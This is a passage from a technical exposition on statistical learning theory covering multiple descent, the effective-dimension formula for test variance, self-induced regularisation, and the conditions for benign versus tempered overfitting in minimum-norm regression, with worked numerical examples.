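A peak occurs when the rank of some part of the data reaches the number of examples in that part. Neither peak is at p = n = 100, and the first occurs when the total rank is only 75, so the total rank reaching n does not account for every peak.

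In *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a general rule that also covers groups with overlapping features. They pair examples with features that vary in them, using each example and each feature at most once and forming as many pairs as possible. The bias is confined to features that at least one such pairing omits. They then remove those features and every example in which any of them varies. The variance diverges if the remaining data contain a set of k features that vary in only k examples in total. These features and examples form a square block, like the full data matrix at p = n.

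The rule depends only on the pattern of zeros. Features that are zero in every example only shift the peak. If half of all features are zero, it moves to p = 2n. If every feature varies in every example and the examples' covariances share eigenvectors, there is a single peak at p = n, however much the variances differ. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this also holds without shared eigenvectors, and their simulations are consistent with this. They prove their theorems for a ridge penalty that shrinks to zero as n grows, and expect but do not prove the same limits for exact interpolation.

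Extra peaks also appeared in two more practical settings. The first was data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of each training example. With 100 original examples and five copies of each, made by shuffling features within small blocks, the test error had peaks that the original data did not produce. The second combined real gene expression data with artificial samples from a generative network, and gave two peaks. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed multiple descent deliberately. It showed that a suitable choice of distribution for each new feature can raise or lower the error at every step, which allows any number of peaks at chosen places.

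### Does the curve join two kinds of complexity?

Curth and colleagues dispute the usual view that double descent shows a failure of the classical U-shaped curve. They argue that the horizontal axis joins two different ways of adding parameters, each with an ordinary curve of its own. They support this by repeating the experiments on trees, boosting and linear regression from the paper that introduced the term.

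The tree experiment is the clearest. It first adds leaves to a single tree and, once the tree cannot grow further, adds parameters by averaging more full-sized trees. The error peaks exactly at the switch. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve, and when they varied only the number of trees, it fell and levelled off. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. The boosting experiment has a similar switch, from adding rounds to averaging more models.

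In linear regression, the number of directions that the model fits stops growing at p = n, and later features only change those directions. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by choosing how many principal components (the directions in which the training inputs vary most) to fit. Fitting more components with the number of features fixed gave a U-shaped error curve, while adding features with the number of components fixed lowered the error throughout. By alternating between the two, they produced several error peaks, some in models that never interpolated the data.

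*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* had made a related proposal two years earlier, that ordinary and minimum-norm least squares be treated as two different procedures. Plotting the error against the paper's measure of complexity turned the double descent curve into two similar U-shaped curves over a comparable range. Curth and colleagues obtain a similar result with an effective number of parameters for new inputs. For a model whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, this number is n times the sum of squared weights, averaged over those inputs.

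For trees and boosting the objection is convincing, since the peak occurs where the experimenter changes the method. For linear regression the objection is correct about the mechanism and agrees with the rank argument, in which the number of fitted directions stops growing at n while the singular values continue to grow. Curth and colleagues themselves show that extra features make the fitted components better conditioned. But the same formula, X⁺y, applies on both sides of p = n, and using it with 100 examples and 100 independent features gives very poor predictions, so the peak in linear regression is not an artefact of plotting.

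The folded curve also explains less than it seems to, because it plots the error against a multiple of one of the error's own components. For fixed inputs and independent noise of equal variance, the effective number of parameters on new inputs is exactly n/σ² times the test variance. This number does not determine the total error. With 100 examples, ‖θ*‖² = 4 and σ² = 1, models with 20 and 500 independent features both have about 25 effective parameters, but their errors are 0.25 and 3.45, a difference due entirely to bias.

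Curth and colleagues exclude deep learning from their argument and leave open whether neural networks also combine two kinds of complexity as they grow. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a complete theory of double descent in neural networks as still out of reach, although rigorous results exist for linear regression, random features and kernel methods.

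## Effective dimension: how the covariance spectrum sets the test variance

When inputs vary equally in every direction, the test variance beyond the threshold is about σ²n/(p − n), which depends only on the noise, n and p. Real features usually vary far more in some directions than in others. The spectrum of the population covariance Σ is the list of its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_p, each of which is the variance of the inputs along one of p perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of Σ. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, proved an early result about how the spectrum affects ridge regression. The limiting error depends only on the spectrum, the signal strength and p/n if the signal is spread at random over the features and n and p grow in proportion. Later work extended the theory to the minimum-norm solution, whose variance has a short formula.

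### The formula

Suppose Σ has more than n nonzero eigenvalues. First find the positive number κ for which

λ₁/(λ₁ + κ) + … + λ_p/(λ_p + κ) = n.

There is exactly one, because the left side falls steadily towards zero as κ grows. Then square each term and add again to get the effective dimension,

df₂ = λ₁²/(λ₁ + κ)² + … + λ_p²/(λ_p + κ)².

The test variance is approximately

σ²df₂/(n − df₂).

*Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) and *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (Bach, 2023) give this form. Hastie and colleagues give an equivalent form in different notation, although their general variance formula omits a factor that appears when they apply it.

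The term λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is the average share of direction i that lies in the row space of X. It is close to 1 when λᵢ is far above κ, close to 0 when λᵢ is far below κ, and one half when they are equal. The shares add up to the trace of the projection X⁺X, which equals its rank, n. So the first sum is n for every spectrum, and the spectrum only determines how that total is divided among the p directions.

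The distribution of shares across directions matters because df₂ sums their squares. If 100 directions have shares near 1, they contribute about 100 to both the sum of the shares and df₂. If 10,000 directions have shares of 0.01, they also contribute 100 to the sum of the shares, but only 1 to df₂.

The parameter count sets a lower limit on the test variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if p shares sum to n, their squares sum to at least n²/p, with equality only when all the shares are equal. For given n and p, equal eigenvalues therefore give the smallest test variance the formula allows, σ²n/(p − n). A small test variance requires p to be much larger than n, but a large p does not guarantee one.

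### Where κ comes from

We can derive the shares from the distances dᵢ used for double descent, where dᵢ is the distance from training input xᵢ to the span of the others. Let wᵢ be the part of xᵢ outside that span, divided by dᵢ². It has inner product 1 with xᵢ and 0 with every other training input, so w₁, …, w_n are the columns of X⁺, and

X⁺X = w₁x₁ᵀ + … + w_nx_nᵀ.

Let e be an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, and let q be its average share, the mean of eᵀX⁺Xe. In high dimensions the dᵢ² are usually all close to some common value d². Averaging the term (eᵀwᵢ)(xᵢᵀe) over xᵢ, with the other inputs fixed, gives λ/d² times the share of e outside the span of the others. Leaving out one example barely changes that share, so it is about 1 − q. Adding the n terms gives

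q = nλ(1 − q)/d², and hence q = λ/(λ + d²/n).

Therefore κ = d²/n, which measures how far a typical training input lies from the span of the others. The terms 1/dᵢ² sum to the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, so we can estimate κ from the training inputs as the reciprocal of that trace, without knowing Σ. Bach derives the same relation from random matrix theory.

For the variance, replacing the random row space by its average gives σ²df₂/n, which is too small because the row space also fluctuates. Cheng and Montanari account for this with an equivalent problem that has the same error. In it, the analyst measures the signal along each eigenvector separately, with independent noise, and applies ridge regression with penalty κ. The noise variance in each direction is ω²/n, where ω² is σ² plus the model's own error on new inputs. If there is no signal, that error is the test variance V, so

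V = (σ² + V)df₂/n.

Solving for V gives the formula. If there is a signal, the squared bias on new inputs has a similar form: the sum over i of λᵢθᵢ²κ²/(λᵢ + κ)², divided by 1 − df₂/n, where θᵢ is the component of θ* along the ith eigenvector.

### Checking it on known cases

If all the eigenvalues are 1, the equation for κ is p/(1 + κ) = n, so κ = p/n − 1. Each share is n/p, which gives df₂ = n²/p and a test variance of

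σ²(n²/p)/(n − n²/p) = σ²n/(p − n).

The exact average for Gaussian inputs has p − n − 1 in the denominator, so the approximation is less accurate near the threshold. With 100 examples and 105 features, the approximation gives 20σ², while the exact average is 25σ².

Oravkin and Rebeschini's population, with twice as many features as examples, is a better test because half of its eigenvalues are ρ₁ and half are ρ₂. Solving for κ gives √(ρ₁ρ₂), and substituting this into the variance formula reproduces the corrected limit given earlier.

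The formula also covers models below the threshold, which have fewer parameters than examples. For these models, κ is zero and every share is 1, so df₂ = p and the variance is σ²p/(n − p), the large-sample form of the classical result.

Bach also considers eigenvalues that follow a power law, λ_k = k^(−α) with α > 1, and finds that κ is proportional to n^(−α). When p is far larger than n, df₂ is then (1 − 1/α)n, so the test variance is (α − 1)σ² regardless of n. At α = 2 it is σ², as large as the in-sample variance. Such spectra fall outside Bach's assumptions, but he reports that the formulas matched his simulations.

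### Five strong directions and 10,000 weak ones

Suppose there are 100 examples, and the inputs have five strong directions with eigenvalue 100 and 10,000 weak directions with eigenvalue 0.001. The model has 10,005 parameters, and X has rank 100. The equation for κ is

500/(100 + κ) + 10/(0.001 + κ) = 100.

If κ is small compared with 100, the first term is close to 5, so the second must be close to 95. κ is therefore near 10/95, and a more precise value is 0.104.

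| | Strong | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | 5 | 10,000 | 10,005 |
| Eigenvalue | 100 | 0.001 | |
| Share in the row space | 0.999 | 0.0095 | |
| Sum of shares | 4.99 | 95.01 | 100 |
| Sum of squared shares (df₂) | 4.99 | 0.90 | 5.89 |

The test variance is 5.89σ²/94.11, or about 0.063σ². Least squares on the five strong features alone would have a test variance of 5σ²/94, or about 0.053σ². Adding 10,000 features and fitting every noisy label exactly increases the test variance by only about 0.01σ², although it raises the in-sample variance from 0.05σ² to σ².

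The number of weak directions matters even if their total variance does not change. In the following table it is always 10, and the rank is always 100:

| Weak directions | Eigenvalue of each | κ | df₂ | Test variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 50.1 | 1.00σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 14.0 | 0.16σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.104 | 5.9 | 0.063σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.105 | 5.1 | 0.054σ² |

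As the same variance is divided among more directions, the test variance approaches that of the five-feature regression.

A low variance is useful only if the signal is in the strong directions. Suppose the signal contributes a variance of 1 to the labels. With 10,000 weak directions, the squared bias is about 0.000001 if the signal lies along one strong direction and 1.04 if it lies along one weak direction. The latter is slightly worse than always predicting zero, because the model learns less than 1% of the signal and the rest disturbs the fit like additional noise.

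### How the weak directions act as a penalty

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, explain the low variance by splitting the data matrix into strong and weak columns. Write X = [S W], where S has the five strong features and W the 10,000 weak ones. Then

XXᵀ = SSᵀ + WWᵀ.

The weak parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular, as is the measurement noise in the latent-space model. Each weak part has a squared length of about 10, so WWᵀ is close to 10 times the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ lie roughly between 8 and 12, by the Bai–Yin law.

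Substituting this into the minimum-norm formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives the parameters on the strong features,

θ̂_S ≈ Sᵀ(SSᵀ + 10I)⁻¹y.

This is the ridge solution for S alone with an implicit penalty of 10. The eigenvalues of SᵀS are around 10,000, so the penalty shrinks the strong parameters by only about 0.1%.

Ridge regression leaves training errors, e = y − Sθ̂_S, and the weak features fit these. Their parameters are approximately Wᵀe/10. At the training inputs, their predictions are WWᵀe/10, which is close to e, so the complete model interpolates. At a new input with weak part w, the contribution is the sum of (wᵀwᵢ)eᵢ/10, where wᵢ is here the weak part of training input i. The inner product of wᵢ with itself is about 10, but its inner product with w has a variance of only 0.01. The training errors contain about 95σ² of noise in total, so the variance of this contribution is

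0.01 × 95σ²/100 ≈ 0.01σ².

The weak features thus absorb nearly all the noise at the training inputs and reproduce very little of it elsewhere.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this self-induced regularisation. They distinguish it from implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient descent to choose the minimum-norm solution among all interpolators. Self-induced regularisation depends on the data and requires the sum of the weak eigenvalues to be at least a constant multiple of n times the largest of them, so that the eigenvalues of WWᵀ are similar in size. With only 200 weak directions, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ range from about 0.9 to 29. Some combinations of the labels are then barely penalised, and the test variance rises to σ².

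In the 10,000-direction example, the formula gives nκ = 10.4, close to the penalty of 10. Most of the difference comes from the strong features. Bach shows that ridge regression on random inputs behaves like ridge regression on a fixed design with a somewhat larger penalty, and he also calls this increase self-induced. An explicit ridge penalty λ raises κ further, because it changes the right side of the equation for κ from n to n − λ/κ.

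Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, object that the strong–weak split bounds the error only up to unspecified constants and does not explain exactly how the penalty arises. They prove that the minimum-norm solution has approximately the same distribution as the ridge solution in the equivalent problem with penalty κ, so their result covers other measures of error besides average squared error. They prove this for n and p of similar size and conjecture that it extends further. The split still makes it easier to see where the noise goes, and it gives nearly the same numbers in the example.

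### When the approximation is proved

The proofs generally assume that each input is x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and light tails. Gaussian inputs satisfy this, as do suitable linear combinations of independent random signs. Hastie and colleagues also require the eigenvalues to lie between fixed positive bounds, and p/n to be bounded and not too close to 1. Their theorem bounds the error of the approximation by a constant times n^(−1/7), though they expect the true error to shrink like n^(−1/2). At n = 100, n^(−1/7) is 0.52 before multiplying by the constant, so the bound is too loose to confirm a variance of 0.063σ².

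Cheng and Montanari do not require n and p to be comparable, and they allow infinitely many features if the eigenvalues have a finite sum. They bound the error as a fraction of the variance, so the approximation is informative even when the variance is tiny. They can also replace independence with a concentration condition, under which certain smooth functions of z stay close to their averages. For exact interpolation, the theorem also requires that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂ not be too small compared with κ.

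Even the concentration condition excludes most nonlinear kernel methods, which are linear regressions on a very large or infinite set of features computed from each input. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, extend the approximation to many of these. They assume concentration for the strong features and require the weak features to contribute a matrix close to a multiple of the identity, much like WWᵀ above. They also compare the approximation's predictions with interpolating kernel regressions trained on up to 20,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using a spectrum and signal estimated from 25,000 images. They report excellent agreement for the total error, but don't test the variance separately.

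Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, simulated a spectrum like the one in the example, with five large eigenvalues and a flat tail, using 150 examples and about 3,000 features. The predicted error was 0.0303, and the average over 100 simulations was 0.0296, with a standard error of 0.0006. The agreement was similar when the inputs were built from random signs instead of Gaussians.

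These results describe typical data sets. An unlucky draw of the training inputs can produce a much larger variance. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) points out that a few small positive eigenvalues of Σ̂ can dominate the upper tail of the error.

### Where the spectrum is not enough

No formula based on the spectrum alone can be right for every population, because the covariance does not completely describe the inputs. Suppose we multiply each standard Gaussian input by its own random scale g, where g² is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability. The features are no longer independent, because they share a scale, but they are still uncorrelated. The average of g² is 1, so Σ is still the identity matrix, and κ and df₂ do not change. But dᵢ² is multiplied by gᵢ², because rescaling the other inputs does not change their span. The average test variance is therefore multiplied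 by the average of 1/g², which is 5.26. With 100 examples and 200 features, it rises from 1.01σ² to 5.3σ².

Imanov and colleagues found a similar failure with real images. They took 1,797 small images of handwritten digits and computed 3,000 features from each, every one a random weighted sum of the pixels with negative values set to zero. They treated the 1,797 images as the entire population, so they knew its covariance exactly. They then changed the variance of selected directions and measured the test variance with 300 training images. They report the results as df₂/n, which convert to these test variances:

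| Change to the features | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11σ² | 1.27σ² |
| 5 strongest directions, variance × 1,000 | 1.11σ² | 1.28σ² |
| 20 strongest directions, variance × 1,000 | 1.11σ² | 3.44σ² |
| 300 weak directions, variance × 1,000 | 2.70σ² | 2.66σ² |

The theory accurately predicted the effect of changing the 300 weak directions, which moved many eigenvalues past κ. But the formula predicts almost no change from amplifying the 20 strongest directions, because their shares were already close to 1, and the simulated variance nearly tripled. Two ways of computing the solution agreed to ten digits, so a numerical error is unlikely.

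Imanov and colleagues attribute the jump to dependence between the strong and weak coordinates of real images. Coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ are always uncorrelated, but the size of an image's weak part can still depend on its strong part. WWᵀ then penalises examples unequally, and the penalty can vary with the strong features.

They found another discrepancy in a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units. They updated its first layer with one gradient step and then used the hidden units as fixed features for fitting pure noise. The formula was accurate for small and moderate steps, but for the largest step it gave a test variance of 0.98σ², while the simulated value was 1.87σ². At that step size, many of the units had saturated (their outputs were stuck near their extreme values), and the features were far from Gaussian.

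## Benign overfitting: when fitted noise does almost no harm

In the example with five strong and 10,000 weak directions, the minimum-norm solution fits 100 noisy labels exactly, yet its test variance is only 0.063σ². Bartlett and colleagues called this benign overfitting and worked out which covariances allow it in linear regression. Overfitting is benign if a model fits every noisy label exactly and its test error still approaches the best possible error as n grows. The best possible squared error on fresh labels is σ², so the excess error, which is the squared bias plus the test variance, must go to zero.

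### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Benign overfitting is a property of a sequence of problems, one for each sample size n, so a small variance at one n does not establish it. If the population in the example stays the same while n rises from 100 to 5,000, the df₂ formula gives a test variance of about σ². The number of weak directions would have to grow faster than n for the overfitting to stay benign.

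Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, divide learning methods into three kinds by the limit of their expected test error:

| Kind | Test error as n grows | Example of an interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | approaches σ² | averaging the training labels, with weights that become infinite at each training input |
| Tempered | approaches a finite value above σ² | copying the label of the nearest training input |
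| Catastrophic | grows without limit | least squares on random features with p = n |

Copying the nearest label leaves an excess error of σ², because each prediction contains the full noise of one label. For the minimum-norm solution, the test variance due to noise is σ²v/(1 − v), where v = df₂/n. Imanov and colleagues classify this variance by the limit of v. It vanishes if v approaches 0, stays positive and finite if v approaches a value between 0 and 1, and diverges if v approaches 1.

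Power-law spectra are tempered. For eigenvalues k^(−α) with α > 1, the test variance approaches (α − 1)σ², as Bach also found, and adding the noise in the fresh labels gives a test error of ασ². Mallinar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 1,024 examples. They also found that eigenvalues proportional to 1/(k ln^β k) with β > 1 are benign and that eigenvalues proportional to k^(−ln k) are catastrophic. This suggests that, in general, decay slower than every power law with α > 1 is benign and decay faster than every power law is catastrophic. They do not give a complete proof, and their calculations start from the same approximation as the df₂ formula.

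For inputs in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel follow a power law with α = 1 + 1/d, so interpolating with it adds about σ²/d of excess error, which is σ² in one dimension and 0.1σ² in ten. Tempered overfitting therefore varies widely in severity, and its mildest cases may be hard to tell from benign overfitting in practice. The eigenvalues of the smoother Gaussian kernel decay faster than any power law, and interpolating with it is catastrophic.

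### The effective ranks r_k and R_k

To state which covariances are benign, Bartlett and colleagues use two measures of the spectrum. List the eigenvalues of Σ from largest to smallest and remove the first k. The effective ranks of the remaining tail are

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If all p eigenvalues are equal, removing k of them leaves p − k equal ones, and both effective ranks are p − k. Unequal eigenvalues reduce both, and r_k falls further because it depends on the single largest eigenvalue in the tail. For instance, if the tail has one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, they sum to 11, so r_k is 11 and R_k is 121/1.01, or about 120, although the tail has 10,001 directions. R_k always lies between r_k and r_k².

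The effective ranks describe the population and can be far larger than n, whereas the rank r of the data matrix X cannot exceed n. The effective ranks also give little weight to directions of relatively low variance. In the example with five strong directions, X has rank 100. The effective ranks of the whole spectrum are r₀ = 5.1 and R₀ = 5.2, because the strong directions dominate it. Without those five directions, r₅ and R₅ are both 10,000.

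Low variance requires few strong directions compared with n, and a tail whose effective rank is large compared with n. Low bias also depends on which directions contain the signal. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) summarises earlier work on the minimum-norm solution: the strong part should have relatively low dimension and contain most of the signal, and the rest should have many directions of similar variance.

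### The theorem

Bartlett and colleagues divide the spectrum at k*, the smallest k for which

r_k ≥ bn,

where b is a constant greater than 1. The first k* directions count as strong and the others as the tail.

As in most proofs of the df₂ formula, they assume that x = Σ^(1/2)z, where z has independent entries with light tails (here, no heavier than a Gaussian's up to a constant scale). They also assume that the true relationship is linear, that the label noise has similarly light tails, and that the data still span n dimensions after projection away from any one eigenvector of Σ. A linear model with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise satisfies all these assumptions if Σ has rank greater than n.

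If k* is at least a certain constant fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise, the contribution of the noise is

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

up to constant factors in both directions. The upper bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and includes an extra factor of log(1/δ). The lower bound holds for the expected error. Because the two have the same form, the noise becomes harmless exactly when k*/n and n/R_{k*} both go to zero.

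The signal has a separate condition. For a fixed δ and large n, the upper bound on the error also contains a constant times

‖θ*‖²λ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)}.

This goes to zero if ‖θ*‖²λ₁ stays bounded and r₀, the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the largest, is small compared with n. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariances benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero.

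Their converse for the signal is weaker than the one for the noise. If r₀ exceeds a constant multiple of n log(1 + r₀), then for Gaussian inputs, a suitable noise level and any given length, some θ* of that length has an excess error of at least a constant times ‖θ*‖²λ₁, with probability at least 1/4. As *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* points out, this leaves a logarithmic gap between the sufficient and necessary conditions. The converse also concerns only the worst θ*, and a particular signal can still have a small excess error under a covariance that fails the condition. The three limits therefore guarantee benign overfitting, but it can also occur without them.

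### What the constants leave open

Bartlett and colleagues do not give values for the constants in the theorem, which depend only on the tails of z. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales, but does not guarantee that a particular model has a small error at n = 100.

Without the constants, the noise expression is often close to the df₂ formula. For five strong and 10,000 weak directions, it is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, compared with a test variance of 0.063σ². With 1,000 weak directions, the two values are 0.15 and 0.16σ². With 200, they are 0.55 and σ², but the first value assumes k* = 5, which holds only if the unknown constant b is at most 2. If b is larger, no k satisfies r_k ≥ bn, and the theorem gives only the lower bound.

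This ambiguity disappears as n grows. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* proves that if a sequence of covariances satisfies the three conditions for one positive value of b, it satisfies them for every other. Imanov and colleagues also supply explicit constants for the df₂ approximation. If k is the number of eigenvalues at or above κ, and k is at most n/2, then

¼[k/n + n/(4R_k)] ≤ df₂/n ≤ k/n + 4n/R_k.

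In the example these limits are 0.013 and 0.09, and df₂/n is 0.059.

The bound for the signal can be much looser. For the earlier signal along one strong direction, ‖θ*‖²λ₁ is 1 and √(r₀/n) is 0.23, but the squared bias is about 0.000001.

The light-tail assumption may also be stronger than necessary. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) derives a sufficient condition for benign overfitting, based on effective rank, that covers some heavy-tailed inputs. The main requirement is a small-ball condition, which limits how often the component of an input along any direction can be close to zero.

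### Why the noise has two terms

The proof writes the test variance as a sum over the eigenvectors e_i of Σ. Let z_i = Xe_i/√λ_i, which contains the n training coordinates along e_i, scaled to variance 1. Then

XXᵀ = λ₁z₁z₁ᵀ + λ₂z₂z₂ᵀ + …,

and the test variance is σ² times the sum over i of

λ_i² z_iᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²z_i.

The tail, meaning the directions after the first k, contributes a random matrix to XXᵀ. The mean of this matrix is T times the identity, where T is the sum of the tail eigenvalues λ_{k+1}, λ_{k+2}, …. With high probability, its eigenvalues differ from T by at most T/2 plus a constant times nλ_{k+1}. The condition r_k ≥ bn means that T is at least bnλ_{k+1}, so if b is large enough, every eigenvalue of the matrix is within a constant factor of T. The tail then acts as the implicit ridge penalty described earlier, with a value of about T.

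We can now estimate the contribution of a tail direction by replacing XXᵀ with T times the identity. Since z_i has squared length of about n, the contribution is about nλ_i²/T². Summing over the tail directions gives n/R_k. The strong directions make some eigenvalues of XXᵀ larger than T, but this can only reduce the tail's contribution.

For a strong direction, let A be XXᵀ without the term λ_i z_i z_iᵀ. A standard formula for the inverse of such a sum turns the contribution into

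λ_i² z_iᵀA⁻²z_i/(1 + λ_i z_iᵀA⁻¹z_i)².

When λ_i is large, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and λ_i cancels, leaving z_iᵀA⁻²z_i/(z_iᵀA⁻¹z_i)². If A is about T times the identity, this ratio is about (n/T²)/(n/T)², or 1/n. The other strong directions alter A in only a few of its n dimensions, so they barely change the ratio. Each strong direction therefore adds about σ²/n to the variance, the same as a parameter in the classical in-sample formula, and k* of them add about σ²k*/n.

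The proof of the lower bound also shows why k* matters. Whenever r_k is less than bn, the variance is at least a constant times σ²(k + 1)/n, so the variance cannot go to zero if r_k stays below bn until k is a fixed fraction of n.

### Which spectra are benign

For a population that stays fixed as n grows, the conditions are very restrictive. Bartlett and colleagues consider infinitely many directions with eigenvalues

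λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1),

and prove that this spectrum is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. If α is less than 1, or α = 1 and β is at most 1, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum and r₀ is infinite. If α is greater than 1, r_k grows only in proportion to k. Reaching bn then takes a number of directions proportional to n, so k*/n cannot go to zero.

In the narrow benign range, r_k grows like k ln k, just fast enough for k*/n to tend to zero. But convergence is very slow. Both noise terms shrink in proportion to 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves them.

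Many more spectra are benign if the population can change with n and has a finite dimension p that grows faster than n. For example, the eigenvalues 1/√k for k up to p are benign if p/n goes to infinity while p/n² goes to zero. With 1,000 examples, p should therefore be well above 1,000 and well below a million. The upper limit comes from the signal condition, which requires r₀, here about 2√p, to stay small compared with n. The variance alone would keep falling as p grew.

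A spectrum that decays exponentially can also become benign when a little noise is added to the features. Suppose the eigenvalues fall like e^(−k/τ), and independent noise adds variance a to each of the p features. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance, ap, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The exponential part falls below ap/n after about τ ln(n/(ap)) directions, which determines k*. If ap were exponentially small, k* would be proportional to n. With n = 1,000, p = 1,000,000, ap = 1 and τ = 1, k* is about 7 if b is near 1, and each noise term is below 0.01.

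From these examples, Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is typical of spaces with a very large but finite dimension, and unusual in a fixed infinite-dimensional space. Mallinar and colleagues object that a real task has inputs of fixed dimension, however many examples someone collects. They know of no standard kernel whose eigenvalues decay slowly enough for benign overfitting in a fixed dimension, and argue that tempered overfitting is therefore more realistic. The two positions are compatible because they describe different limits. At a single sample size, the sizes of k*/n and n/R_{k*} are what matter, and both can be small enough to be useful on the way to either limit.

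### The least that any interpolator pays for noise

With an unfavourable covariance, the minimum-norm solution can have a large test variance even when another interpolator would do better. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) calculate the smallest excess error that any interpolator can have, even one chosen with full knowledge of θ* and Σ.

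Every interpolator θ satisfies Xθ = Xθ* + ε, so its parameter error must satisfy X(θ − θ*) = ε. Its excess error is (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*). If Σ is invertible, define

u = Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ*) and B = XΣ^(−1/2).

The features in B are whitened, which means that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The constraint becomes Bu = ε, and the excess error becomes ‖u‖². The best interpolator therefore corresponds to the minimum-norm solution for u, and its excess error is

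εᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ε.

This is at least ‖ε‖² divided by the largest eigenvalue of BBᵀ. If the inputs are Gaussian, the entries of B are independent standard Gaussians whatever Σ is. The largest eigenvalue is then at most (√p + 2√n)² with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/2). For Gaussian noise and any δ between 0 and 1, ‖ε‖² is at least nσ²(1 − δ) with probability at least 1 − e^(−nδ²/8). When both hold, every interpolator has an excess error of at least

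σ²n(1 − δ)/(√p + 2√n)².

The corollary in the paper adds σ² to this bound. The proof does not support this term, because excess error by definition already excludes the noise in the fresh labels.

When p is much larger than n, the bound is of order σ²n/p, and Muthukumar and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same order for the best interpolator. The average can also be calculated exactly. For p ≥ n + 2, averaging over the noise gives σ² times the trace of (BBᵀ)⁻¹, and the Wishart calculation used for double descent gives

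σ²n/(p − n − 1).

With 100 examples and 10,005 features, this minimum is 0.010σ², about a sixth of the minimum-norm solution's variance in the example. Reaching it requires knowing θ*, which would make interpolation unnecessary.

When the features are Gaussian with an invertible covariance, benign overfitting therefore requires p to grow faster than n. If p stays at 10n, the average excess error is never below about σ²/9. Extra parameters increase the variance in the classical formula, but here harmless interpolation is impossible without enough of them. The result also applies to interpolators that minimise other norms.

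For whitened features with light tails, the minimum is still of order σ²n/p. For bounded features such as sines and cosines, the proved lower bound is smaller by a factor of ln n. With infinitely many features the bound is zero, so it does not rule out benign overfitting, but the power-law spectra show that having infinitely many parameters does not guarantee it.

### Signal bleed

Spreading the fitted noise over many features reduces the variance, but the minimum-norm solution spreads the signal in the same way. Muthukumar and colleagues call this signal bleed and illustrate it with Fourier features, which are waves of different frequencies.

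Suppose there are n evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, and the true function is the constant 1, which is the wave of frequency zero. Waves of frequency n, 2n, 3n and so on complete a whole number of cycles between neighbouring inputs, so they also equal 1 at every training input. In signal processing, these waves are called aliases of the constant. They fit the training data exactly as well as the constant does, although they differ from it between the inputs.

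With 10 inputs and 100 features, the constant and nine aliases have identical columns in X. The minimum-norm solution gives each a weight of 0.1. It fits the training labels perfectly but recovers only a tenth of the constant, and the nine aliases add oscillations between the inputs. The squared bias is

(1 − 0.1)² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9.

The other features form similar groups of ten, and sharing the noise within each group reduces the total test variance to 0.1σ². As p grows, the variance σ²n/p goes to zero, but the squared bias 1 − n/p approaches 1, which is the error of predicting zero. The bias is the same as it was for independent Gaussian features of equal variance.

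Rescaling the features can protect the signal. Let λ_k be the squared scale of the wave of frequency k, which is also its eigenvalue in the population covariance. The fraction of the constant that survives is

λ₀/(λ₀ + λ_n + λ_{2n} + …).

If the constant feature is ten times larger than the others, its eigenvalue is 100 and the surviving fraction is 100/109, or 0.92. The squared bias falls from 0.9 to 0.008, but the variance rises from 0.1σ² to 0.17σ² because more of the noise in the average label stays in the constant feature.

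This formula helps explain the signal condition in the theorem. Roughly one feature in every n is an alias, so the aliases' eigenvalues add up to roughly the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by n. The signal survives if its eigenvalue is much larger than this. For a signal in the strongest direction, that means r₀/n must be small. The condition is stricter for a signal in a weaker direction.

Muthukumar and colleagues also give an example where adding features works well. The labels are 10 noisy measurements of a constant, and the features are independent Gaussians with mean 1 and variance 0.01. As in the latent-space model, every feature measures the same signal with noise, so adding features does not dilute the signal. As p grows, the minimum-norm prediction approaches a value very close to the mean of the 10 labels, with a variance close to σ²/10.

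### How stable is benign overfitting?

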